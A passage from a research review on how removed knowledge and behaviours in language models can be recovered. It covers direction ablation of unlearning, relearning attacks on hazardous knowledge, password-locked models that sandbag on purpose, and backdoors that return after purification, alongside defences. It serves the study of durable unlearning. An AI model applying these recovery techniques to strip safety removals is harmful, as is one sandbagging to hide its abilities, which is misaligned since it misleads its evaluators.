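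The developer doesn't always know the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases, the best removals were less thorough, cutting French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. They still used triggered prompts to choose the features, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would probably do worse. There was some evidence that one removal might cover several triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French and German triggers shared features in 13 of the 27 layers where the researchers could compare them, but in the 1-billion-parameter model they shared none.

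In the main experiments, nobody tried to restore the switch while the features were missing, whether with altered phrases, a new search for features or fine-tuning. The drops of 79 points for French and 92 for German therefore show how well the removal worked against the original triggers, but not how long it would last. The removal is also only a hook, which anyone with the weights can leave out. Because the backdoor uses the model's ordinary ability to write French, a plain request for French can still produce the same output.

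### When ablation undoes unlearning

Ablation can also work against a developer who used a direction to hide something. Suppose an unlearning method leaves a model's knowledge in place but, whenever a forbidden topic comes up, adds a large push c along a fixed direction u. The state h becomes h + cu, and the later layers can no longer produce a sensible answer. An attacker who ablates u gets

(h + cu) − u(u · (h + cu)) = h − u(u · h)

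If a behaviour is suppressed by a push along a direction u, ablating u removes the push, however large it was. The original state also loses its own component along u, but this loss is usually small. Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that some unlearning was suppression of this kind, along directions that an attacker could remove.

The token that Lee and colleagues used to guard hazardous biology may have a similar weakness. If the model's refusals without the token depend on an ordinary refusal direction, an attacker with the weights could ablate that direction and get the answers without finding the token. If the developer had overwritten the facts, or if the method disrupted the model's response to each question in a different way, ablating a single direction would not restore the answers, and the attacker would have to fine-tune the model instead.

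## How little retraining restores unlearned knowledge?

An attacker who fine-tunes a model doesn't have to find the direction or input that the developer removed, because gradient descent changes whichever weights make the training examples more likely. This makes relearning attacks strong, but it also makes it especially hard to tell whether fine-tuning recovered the old knowledge or taught it again.

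### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguished recovering forgotten facts from teaching them again by randomly splitting the facts into two sets, T and V. The developer unlearns both sets. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T, an attack Deeb and Roger call retraining on T, and the researchers test the model on V. The attacker's data doesn't contain the answers in V, so if the model gives them, they were still in its weights.

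The attack can succeed because the developer unlearned both sets in the same way. If the unlearning mostly trained the model to suppress a certain kind of answer, training it to answer the questions in T weakens that suppression, and the answers in V return as well.

This reasoning holds only if T gives away nothing about V. Suppose the facts came from one family's history, and T stated that Anna is Tom's sister and that Tom's father is Karl. A model that had never heard of the family could then work out who Anna's father is. Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts that are close to independent, such as the years of unrelated events. Knowing the year of a treaty doesn't help anyone guess the year of an earthquake. Their standard for complete removal is just as strict. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, then

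I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Someone inspecting the unlearned weights would learn nothing about whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

To measure how far a real method falls short, Deeb and Roger use the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

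The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format doesn't count as recovery. Suppose the original model scores 80% on V after retraining, while the unlearned model scores 30% before retraining and 72% after. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. This slightly overstates recovery because the questions have four options. A model with nothing left to recover would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a rate of 25/80, or 31%. Subtracting the guessing score from both scores gives (72 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 85%.

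Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less likely and other text more likely. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random vector. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from several subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. With 628 facts in T and 157 in V, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

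These models had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. Even when the researchers applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, accuracy on the dates was high after retraining on T.

The result was different for invented names and birth years that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, that is not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are more superficial and so easier to reverse. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining. The sports model's recklessness came from fine-tuning, so a developer might be able to really unlearn it, but deleting the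 rows for ⟨z⟩ isn't an attempt to do that.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the attack can detect facts that are certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birth years by training only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the upper half, so the lower layers must still have held the facts. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years was 35% after unlearning and quickly rose to 83% under the attack. A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because unlearning might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, in which case training on T would not restore the facts in V.

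### Relearning from a handful of examples

An attacker may have far fewer than 628 of the forgotten facts, or none. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models using only background information that anyone could look up. For 15 WMDP questions, they collected public articles, had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general knowledge, and filtered out direct answers to the test questions. A judge model rated Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on its answers to 70 questions, using a scale from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.92 before unlearning, between 1.00 and 1.67 after three kinds of unlearning, and between 5.08 and 5.20 after fine-tuning on the background information. Some of this rise may reflect more fluent writing rather than restored knowledge, because the unlearned model had produced garbled text and the judge rated the general quality of each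 answer.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used even less retraining in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Fine-tuning RMU models on 10 unrelated examples recovered most of their hazardous capabilities.

Newer results are more mixed. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) made a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget 40 questions about TOFU's invented authors and, separately, a set of facts about real people. They then fine-tuned it either on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts, or on 10% or 30% of the forgotten items, and tested it on forgotten items left out of the fine-tuning data. One of their unlearning methods was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to avoid the forgotten answers.

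| Score on forgotten facts | After unlearning | After 1,000 unrelated instructions | After 10% of the forgotten set | After 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors (word overlap), gradient difference | 19.3 | 21.0 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Invented authors, RMU | 14.0 | 20.3 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| Invented authors, NPO | 18.3 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 |
| Real people (multiple choice), gradient difference | 0 | 33.3 | 48.1 | 54.8 |
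| Real people, RMU | 0 | 14.3 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Real people, NPO | 0 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 9.8 |

For the invented authors, retraining on at most four questions and their answers, 10% of the forgotten set, undid nearly all of RMU's effect. But the 40 questions concern only two authors, so they aren't independent, and some of the overlap may come from wording the answers share.

Retraining on unrelated instructions restored much less knowledge than we would expect from the 2024 result with 10 examples. The type of test may explain part of this. Hu and colleagues found that relearning on an RMU model was easy to demonstrate with multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to complete sentences. The questions about invented authors also require written answers. Part of the rise from zero on real people may be a return to guessing, since a model that knows nothing should still get some multiple-choice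 answers right.

NPO resisted retraining well here, but it also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Accuracy on facts about real people fell from 89.2% to 56.3%, compared with 81.0% after gradient difference. NPO failed to resist retraining in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used it to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 23.9%, and retraining on 80% of the forgotten set brought it back to 57.1% on the remaining questions. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers research to mid-2026, found no family of methods that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data.

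### Sentence form can matter more than topic

If relearning data can work without containing the forgotten answers, developers need to know what makes it effective. The BLUR benchmark had suggested that the most important factor is sharing a topic with the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) pointed out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so the model had trained for more steps on some than on others. When they equalized the steps, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, even Lorem ipsum filler worked about as well as on-topic text.

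The filler result may be an artefact of the measure, which counted words shared with the original model's answers. That count can rise when an unlearned model merely returns to its old phrasing. Hu and colleagues ran an experiment that counted a success only when the model wrote a specific forgotten pair of names. Gibberish raised the success rate from 0% to only 9%, while a list of English women's names raised it to 20%.

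Yoon and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which Llama 2 had to forget the full names of some of TOFU's authors. They fine-tuned the unlearned model either on other facts about the same authors or on questions asking for the names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent (ordinary training in reverse), fine-tuning on the facts never brought the names back, even though the facts contained them. Fine-tuning on the questions brought them back after a few steps. This is good evidence of recovery, since the questions did not contain the forgotten names.

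The explanation seems to lie in how the answers begin. Each starts with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and ends with the name. Yoon and colleagues compared the model's average loss on the two parts:

loss ratio = L_phrase / L_name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the method was suppressing the stock phrase more than the name. Fine-tuning on sentences of the same form restored the phrase, and the name came back too. Hu and colleagues found a similar effect with pairs of names that often appeared together in the training text. When a pair had occurred seven times, relearning the first name brought back the second in 8% of tests after 7 training steps and in every test after 17. When a pair had occurred only once, the second name never came back.

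Yoon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in many ways before the unlearning, so that suppressing one phrase would no longer be enough. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, fine-tuning on name questions about other authors didn't bring the names back. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, and its answers there had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct ones instead of 0.10.

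This defence addresses a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A company can screen the customers' data for forbidden topics, but it will probably miss harmless-looking sentences that resemble the forgotten ones only in form.

### Which parts of the model's activity return

Xiao and colleagues looked for a more general explanation in the model's internal activity. They recorded the output of Llama 3.1's feedforward layers on the forgotten text and applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the activity varies along each. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones share the rest.

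Let h₀ be the activity before unlearning, h₁ the activity after it, and h₂ the activity after a relearning attack. Along component v, the share of the unlearning that the attack reversed is

((h₁ − h₂) · v) / ((h₁ − h₀) · v)

If the activity along the direction v was 10 before unlearning, 2 after it and 9 after the attack, the attack restored (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or about 88%, of the activity that unlearning had removed.

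Unlearning turned out to change mainly the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. According to Xiao and colleagues, the dominant components carry features that many texts share, such as topic and sentence structure, so training on T also corrects them for V. Minor components carry details of individual texts. In a simplified linear model of training, they derive that after t steps the attack has reversed a share of about

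1 − exp(−c · σ² · t)

where σ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. Suppose c · σ² is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. After 10 steps, the attack has reversed 99% of the change in the dominant component and 5% of the change in the minor one.

By this formula alone, an attacker would reach 99% on the minor component after 1,000 steps. The researchers argue that more steps don't help in practice, because the corrections from different texts in T mostly cancel out along a minor component. This is plausible for unrelated facts, but less reassuring for a behaviour such as recklessness, which many training examples share.

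Their defence, minor component unlearning, projects the average direction and the top few components out of the model's activity before computing the unlearning loss, steering unlearning towards components that relearning reverses slowly. Unlike directional ablation, the defence uses the projection only during training. Xiao and colleagues combined it with MLP Breaking, which trains the feedforward layers to respond to forgotten text with outputs perpendicular to their old ones. They also tested a gradient filter by Sondej and Yang, which removes from each weight update the directions that many examples share.

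| Accuracy on V after retraining on T | Computer security | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With minor components | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With gradient filter | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With gradient filter and minor components | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Targeting minor components helped in every column, but the gradient filter provided most of the protection, and the gain without it was small. With both, accuracy after the attack was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The explanation is supported by a control experiment, in which removing the same number of middle-ranked or random components instead of the top ones left accuracy in computer security at about 37% after the attack, no better than with the filter alone.

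The tests were small, however, with about 41 questions on computer security and 29 on biology in V, so the 3.3-point gain in biology amounts to about one question. The researchers also chose how many components to remove by looking at accuracy after the attack, which may make the defence look stronger than it would be against a new attack. The method can also be sensitive to how it is set up. When the researchers left the average direction in place, biology accuracy after the attack rose to 35.4%, worse than without the defence. The method did narrow the gap between accuracy before and after the attack in all six tests on two other models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

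### Flat and steep directions

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights. Let F(θ) be a loss that is low when a model with weights θ fails to give the forgotten answers. Ordinary unlearning makes F low at one point. If F rises steeply nearby, a little fine-tuning in almost any direction may bring the answers back. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead looks for weights around which F stays low:

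min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) ]

Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ is the maximum size of that change, so SAM trains the model to withstand the worst small change.

Results for SAM as a defence against retraining are inconsistent so far. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, adding SAM to MLP Breaking with the gradient filter cut accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 28.5% in computer security, a better result than minor component unlearning achieved. In biology, the same addition raised accuracy from 29.7% to 31.4%. With plain gradient ascent, SAM made no useful difference in computer security (57.0% without it and 57.7% with it). Li, Tao and colleagues found that models unlearned with NPO recovered slightly more with SAM (22.6) than without it (18.2) for the invented authors after training on 10% of the forgotten set. These results count against SAM as a dependable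 defence, but they don't rule out that flatness matters, since SAM accounts for only small weight changes and fine-tuning can make large ones.

The attacker's own loss may be more important. Suppose unlearning has moved the weights some distance along a direction in which the relearning loss has curvature λ. If the loss is roughly quadratic, fine-tuning with step size η leaves this fraction of the move after t steps:

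(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

After 50 steps, 0.5% of the move is left with ηλ = 0.1, compared with 95% with ηλ = 0.001. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain the gradient filter, which confines unlearning to directions where the attacker's loss is nearly flat, so fine-tuning reverses it slowly. The protection again depends on the attacker stopping early enough.

### Rehearsing the attack

Update-matched unlearning, the defence that Li and colleagues proposed in *Not All Change Is Damage*, prepares for whole runs of fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forgotten answers, records the resulting change to the weights, Δ, and trains the model to go on withholding the answers after someone has made that change:

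L(φ) = F(θ_φ + Δ) + λ · D(θ₀ + Δ, θ_φ + Δ)

θ₀ is the unlearned model and θ_φ is the version with the defence. D measures how much two models' predictions differ on text that the model should still handle well, and λ is now the weight on this term. The developer repeats the procedure with changes recorded at several points in the run.

Both models in D include the change Δ, because fine-tuning also teaches useful things. If the developer compared the defended model with θ₀ without Δ, training would penalise the defended model for learning anything. Li and colleagues also tested that version, using gradient difference on the invented authors.

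| | Score on forgotten facts after training on 10% of them | Accuracy after learning to classify news |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Comparison with the model before the change | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Comparison with the model after the change | 25.0 | 85.2% |

The two defences resist relearning equally well, but the news task shows that one of them had partly made the model worse at learning in general. A low score after a relearning attack is therefore not enough to show that a defence is selective. Researchers should also check that the model can still learn something new.

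The defence reduced recovery with every unlearning method the researchers tried, but it didn't always prevent it. With the defence, RMU's post-attack score on the invented authors fell from 88.0 to 52.3, so someone with four examples could still recover much of the forgotten material. The rehearsals used low-rank adapters, and the researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### When deleted and kept knowledge overlap

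A developer may also revive deleted knowledge by accident while repairing something else. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) studies an attack that uses deletion requests to damage knowledge nobody asked to remove. The attacker looks for a proxy, which is an entity (such as a person or brand) that is eligible for deletion and whose internal representation overlaps with the target's. Two entities count as overlapping if their representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in some layer, after a correction for variation that all entities share. The attacker asks the company to delete the proxy. The company does so, checks that the proxy is gone, and doesn't notice that the model now gives wrong answers about the target.

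Repairing the target is difficult for the same reason. A simple attempt to restore it also restores the proxy, which the company had a duty to delete. Before unlearning, the researchers' defence estimates which protected entities are at risk. Afterwards, it separates the shared representations and restores the damaged entities. They report that this recovered most of the damaged knowledge without undoing the requested deletions.

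The experiment concerns damage from unlearning, but the overlap also suggests a relearning attack. An attacker might recover knowledge of a deleted entity by fine-tuning the model on permitted facts about an entity that overlaps with it. The two entities may have no obvious connection, so a filter that screens training data by subject might miss the attack.

### Could the attacker have taught the knowledge anyway?

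No unlearning method could prevent an attacker who has all the answers, for example in a good textbook, from fine-tuning a model on them. This attack works whether or not any knowledge survived the unlearning. But some attacks also restore answers that were missing from the attacker's data, which the fine-tuning data alone can't explain. Researchers can check whether those answers really were missing by fine-tuning a model that never had the knowledge on the same data and testing whether it learns them.

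Hu and colleagues ran this comparison on TOFU. Their relearning data mentioned one book by each of ten invented authors, and the attack succeeded if the model then named another book by the same author. Phi-1.5, a small model, never did this after fine-tuning on the relearning data alone. A copy that had learned all the facts and then unlearned them succeeded 40% of the time after 30 steps of the same fine-tuning. The percentage is rough because there were only ten authors, but new learning from the relearning data can't easily explain the difference. The success rate fell to 20% after 60 steps, partly because the model began to imitate the title it had seen in training.

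Deeb and Roger made a similar check with their invented birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these years and fine-tuned it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so T contained almost no information about V.

The comparison is much harder for knowledge from pretraining, because it needs a similar model whose developer filtered the material out of the pretraining data. Without one, we can't tell how much the model learned from the public articles in the WMDP experiment and how much they helped it recover. The best substitute is to retrain the model on some facts and test it on independent ones, as in retraining on T.

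Even when the attacker has every answer, a model never trained on the removed knowledge provides a baseline for how much retraining is needed. If the unlearned model needs 50 examples to reach a certain score and the never-trained model needs 5,000, the unlearning has left the attacker with little retraining to do. If both need 5,000, the developer could hardly have achieved more. Deeb and Roger criticise earlier measurements of relearning time for lacking a reliable baseline of this kind.

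Retraining on T doesn't transfer directly to the sports model, because recklessness can't be split into independent facts. Training on reckless climbing advice would probably make any model more reckless about diving. But the developer could put 200 unrelated invented details, like the rope brand described earlier, in the reckless examples only. After deleting ⟨z⟩, someone playing the attacker would fine-tune the model on answers containing 100 of the details and count how many of the other 100 returned. The same fine-tuning on a copy trained only on the sensible examples would show how many a model could produce by chance.

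## How little fine-tuning reopens a locked capability or a backdoor?

Developers train a password-locked model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They can confirm that the ability is still there by entering the password, whereas after a relearning attack on unlearned knowledge, researchers have to work out whether any of the knowledge had survived the unlearning. Password-locked models are the closest tested counterpart to the sports model, whose recklessness also stays in the weights when its trigger is absent.

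### Building a lock

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, wanted to know whether safety testers could overlook an ability that a model has but doesn't show. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. For programming tasks, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. The locked model programmed about as badly as the weak one until the prompt included the password.

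The training data for ⟨z⟩ has the same structure, with reckless answers in place of strong ones and sensible answers in place of weak ones. In both cases, the model learns two ways of answering and a condition that selects between them.

### One good answer can be enough

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the hidden abilities without the password by fine-tuning on demonstrations (good answers to ordinary prompts). On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often restored most of the performance. One example is too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations.

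How much performance fine-tuning recovered depended on the quality of the demonstrations. After training on demonstrations from a mediocre model, the locked model performed better than that model but usually much worse than it did with the password. Even training on the weak model's bad answers raised performance slightly on two of the four tasks, so almost any fine-tuning may weaken a lock slightly.

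The recovery also spread to subjects the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on programming improved mathematics in a model with both abilities locked. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

In a toy task, very small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

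*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested much larger models. One team hid abilities in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and another team tried to detect this. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both models. One model underperformed on many tasks, and training on one of them usually improved the others too. The other model underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and training on other tasks barely improved its performance on them. It already did those other tasks about as well as it could, so training on them probably did little to change the lock.

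Only part of the improvement was recovery of hidden capabilities. On the hacking challenges, one demonstration raised the score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Models with no hidden capability sometimes improved by 10 points as well. In tic-tac-toe, most models ended up playing almost perfectly because the opponent always made the same moves and the demonstration contained a winning sequence. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which favours lucky results.

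### Why fine-tuning doesn't need the password

A simplified model shows how fine-tuning can open a lock without finding its password. Suppose the locked model gives a strong answer with probability s and a weak one otherwise, where

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wk))

Here k is 1 if the password is present and 0 if it isn't. The number b is the model's default leaning towards strong answers, and w is the password's effect. If b = −7 and w = 14, then s is about 0.001 without the password and 0.999 with it.

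The attacker trains on a demonstration y without the password, so k = 0. Training leaves w alone and changes b by

η(r − s), with r = s · p_strong(y) / [s · p_strong(y) + (1 − s) · p_weak(y)]

where η is the step size, and p_strong(y) and p_weak(y) are the probabilities of y under the two ways of answering. The number r is the probability that an answer like y came from the strong way. Once b is high enough, the model gives strong answers by default and the password is unnecessary.

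The formula may also explain why multiple-choice questions need more demonstrations. A long, correct program might be a million times more likely under the strong way of answering than under the weak way, which makes r almost 1. A single correct letter is at most about four times more likely if the weak way guesses among four options. If s is 0.001, r is only about 0.004 for that letter, and the step is more than 300 times smaller than for the program. Greenblatt and colleagues give a similar explanation, that long answers contain more information and are harder to memorise.

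Real models have no single number b, but some have something like it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied the direction that separates a model's activity with the password from its activity without it. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the activity along this direction was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. When they forced the activity to values in between, accuracy stayed low until roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. Fine-tuning could open such a lock by pushing the activity past that point on every prompt.

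The direction was much the same for different subjects, which helps explain why unlocking spreads. In models with two subjects locked, Le and colleagues found the direction using one subject and moved the model along it on questions about the other. This recovered an average of 91 to 98% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. But the direction did not transfer between kinds of training. It differed between models that underperformed because they were prompted to, because of a trained password, or because of reinforcement learning.

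### When there are no good answers to copy

An attacker or tester who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning, which lets the model produce answers and rewards the good ones. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions. In one, they had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This restored most of the hidden programming ability.

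Reinforcement learning worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very small model that almost never solved the problems. It achieved nothing on a model locked to produce random text. If s, the chance that an answer is strong, is 0.001, a round of 640 answers contains on average fewer than one strong answer, so the method depends on weak answers sometimes being right. Demonstrations avoid this problem because they supply answers the model wouldn't have produced.

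In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in newer reasoning models. Reinforcement learning failed to restore ability in strongly locked models, but fine-tuning on good answers restored it. In one biology task, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80% to 98% in 10 steps.

### Hardened locks and failed attempts

Later work tried to make the locks harder to open. According to Le and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, added circuit breaking to password-locked models. Circuit breaking trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing.

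Le and colleagues fine-tuned eleven models that had plain password locks and 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recovered 90 to 103% of the gap. On a circuit-broken model they built themselves, they recovered at most 19%. Circuit breaking made this particular attack fail without removing the ability, since accuracy with the password stayed within 4 percentage points of the base model's best.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got very different results on the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released.

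| Accuracy without the password | Plain lock, base model | Plain lock, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training a few selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

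On the plain locks, ordinary fine-tuning recovered less of the hidden ability than putting solved examples in the prompt, and its results varied a lot between runs. Training small adjustments to a few attention heads did recover most of the ability. Fine-tuning may have done poorly because Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, while the locks had been trained on questions about hazardous knowledge. Training on the wrong task may leave a lock in place, as with the Llama model that hid only its hacking ability.

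Fine-tuning was the better method for the circuit-broken base model, so circuit breaking doesn't reliably stop fine-tuning. But multiple-choice scores can overstate recovery. When Le and colleagues edited the internal activity of a released circuit-broken model, it appeared to recover 89% of the gap, based on which answer letter it chose. When it wrote freely, recovery fell to 35% and much of the text was incoherent.

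### Backdoors that come back

To remove a backdoor's triggered behaviour for all users, the defender trains the model until the trigger stops working. Researchers call this purification. An attacker who knows the trigger can then fine-tune the purified model on a few poisoned examples to see how fast the backdoor returns.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) restored backdoors that had been removed from image classifiers. They fine-tuned the classifiers for five passes over a mix of clean and poisoned images, using fewer than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack. Triggers that two of the best purification methods had made almost useless then worked about 82% and 85% of the time. The same fine-tuning barely affected a classifier that had never had a backdoor, so the poisoned images were too few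 to teach the backdoor on their own, and the purified models must have kept something of it.

When Min and colleagues purified a classifier by fine-tuning it on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, later fine-tuning did not bring the backdoor back. Defenders usually can't do this because they don't know the trigger. The researchers think the purification lasts because it moves the weights far from the backdoored model, whereas ordinary methods leave them close enough for a little training to move them back.

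Another attack turned the effect of the retraining into small changes to the input images, which reactivated the backdoor in the purified classifier without changing its weights. The original version also worked on clean classifiers, so it was producing the attacker's desired output itself rather than recovering the backdoor. The revised version added a penalty for images that also fooled a thoroughly purified model.

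### Relearned quickly, or never gone?

A returning backdoor may be one that the model relearns quickly, or one that purification never fully disabled. To tell them apart, researchers can measure how often the trigger works before any new training. If it has stopped working, they can use the same kind of baseline as for unlearned knowledge, here a clean model that never had the backdoor:

saving = 1 − (training needed after removal) / (training needed by a clean model)

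*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports an experiment on image classifiers in which a clean model needed 15 passes over the data to learn a backdoor, while models whose backdoor had been removed relearned it in 3 to 6. How quickly the backdoor returns depends strongly on how the defender removed it. With fewer poisoned images, the trigger worked 76% of the time after three passes when one removal method had been used, but only 2% of the time when another had.

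To tell whether retraining restored a backdoor, we need to know how often the trigger worked beforehand. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with backdoors planted in models that describe images. After two kinds of pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor, retraining on 50 poisoned examples was enough to make the trigger highly effective. But before retraining, one of the triggers still worked 59.8% of the time in one pruned model and 0.6% of the time in the other, so only the second model relearned a backdoor it had lost.

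Yang and colleagues' own method removes directions, as in directional ablation, but only from what fine-tuning had added to the weights. If ΔW is that addition and the columns of D are the suspicious directions, the purified weights are

W′ = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

They find D by comparing ΔW with the changes from a short fine-tuning on clean data. Directions that appear only in the suspect model probably belong to the backdoor. Removing three to five of them stopped two of the triggers completely, and re-poisoning then worked much more slowly than on the pruned models. They conclude that the attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. That would be true only if a clean model learned the backdoor equally slowly, and they don't report that comparison.

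In language-model agents, a backdoor's trigger can also survive but lead to a different action. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) considered a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping to remove the unknown one as well. Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, installing the known backdoor alone erased the unknown one about 56% of the time. Otherwise, the old trigger kept working fully or in part, or it set off the new backdoor's action.

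Training the model to ignore the known backdoor removed most of what remained of it. The old trigger then worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When attackers had planted several backdoors, training against one known trigger also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors.

Even so, the models may still have detected the triggers. Huang and colleagues could train a model to flag the known trigger without carrying out the action. In an example where the old backdoor no longer worked, they also found traces of its trigger in the middle layers. Such traces might make relearning faster, but the study did not measure how quickly the backdoors could return.

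### From passwords and backdoors to a deleted token

Fine-tuning opens a password lock by changing what the model does when the password is absent, so it should work just as well when the trigger token has been deleted. An attacker with the weights, or a customer of a fine-tuning service, could train the sports model on a few long, reckless answers without a system prompt. Lee and colleagues' model, which gives hazardous biology answers only after a special token, is even more like a password-locked model. Because its answers are multiple-choice, an attacker might need hundreds of demonstrations instead of one.

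It would be harder to show that such an attack had recovered the sports model's old recklessness, since fine-tuning on a few reckless answers may be enough to make any model reckless. The developer would have to measure how much less fine-tuning the attack needs on this model than on a copy trained only on the sensible examples. Africa and Holmes didn't make that comparison.

An attacker who learns one of these passwords, or a forbidden password used in inoculation, can type it, but can't type a deleted token. Le and colleagues could open plain locks without fine-tuning because they had recorded the model's activity with the password present. When they had to estimate the unlocked state without that recording, they recovered only about 28% of the gap. Someone who downloads the sports model would face the same difficulty, because deletion also prevents them from recording its activity under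 ⟨z⟩.

The backdoor experiments suggest that an attacker could also add a new token and fine-tune the model on a few reckless answers that follow it. Purification changes some of the weights that respond to a trigger, but deleting ⟨z⟩ doesn't. The sports model is therefore more like a model whose backdoor never stopped working than a purified model that relearns quickly.

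## Which removals resist recovery, and what do they cost?

Fine-tuning easily unlocks a password-locked model because the hidden ability is still in its weights. To make a removal last, a developer has to leave less of the ability in the weights for an attacker to recover. One option is to train the model so that the unwanted behaviour forms in a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters. Another is to leave the relevant material out of the training data so that the model never learns the behaviour. At best, with either method, an attacker would need as much training to instil the behaviour as they would with a model that never had it.

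### Choosing in advance where a behaviour forms

It is hard to find all the parameters behind a behaviour once training is over. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, avoided the search by deciding beforehand which parameters each training example could change. In its simplest form, gradient routing divides the weights into a set θ_R to keep and a set θ_F to delete. A training step on example x, with loss L and step size η, is then

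θ_F ← θ_F − η · ∇_F L(x)

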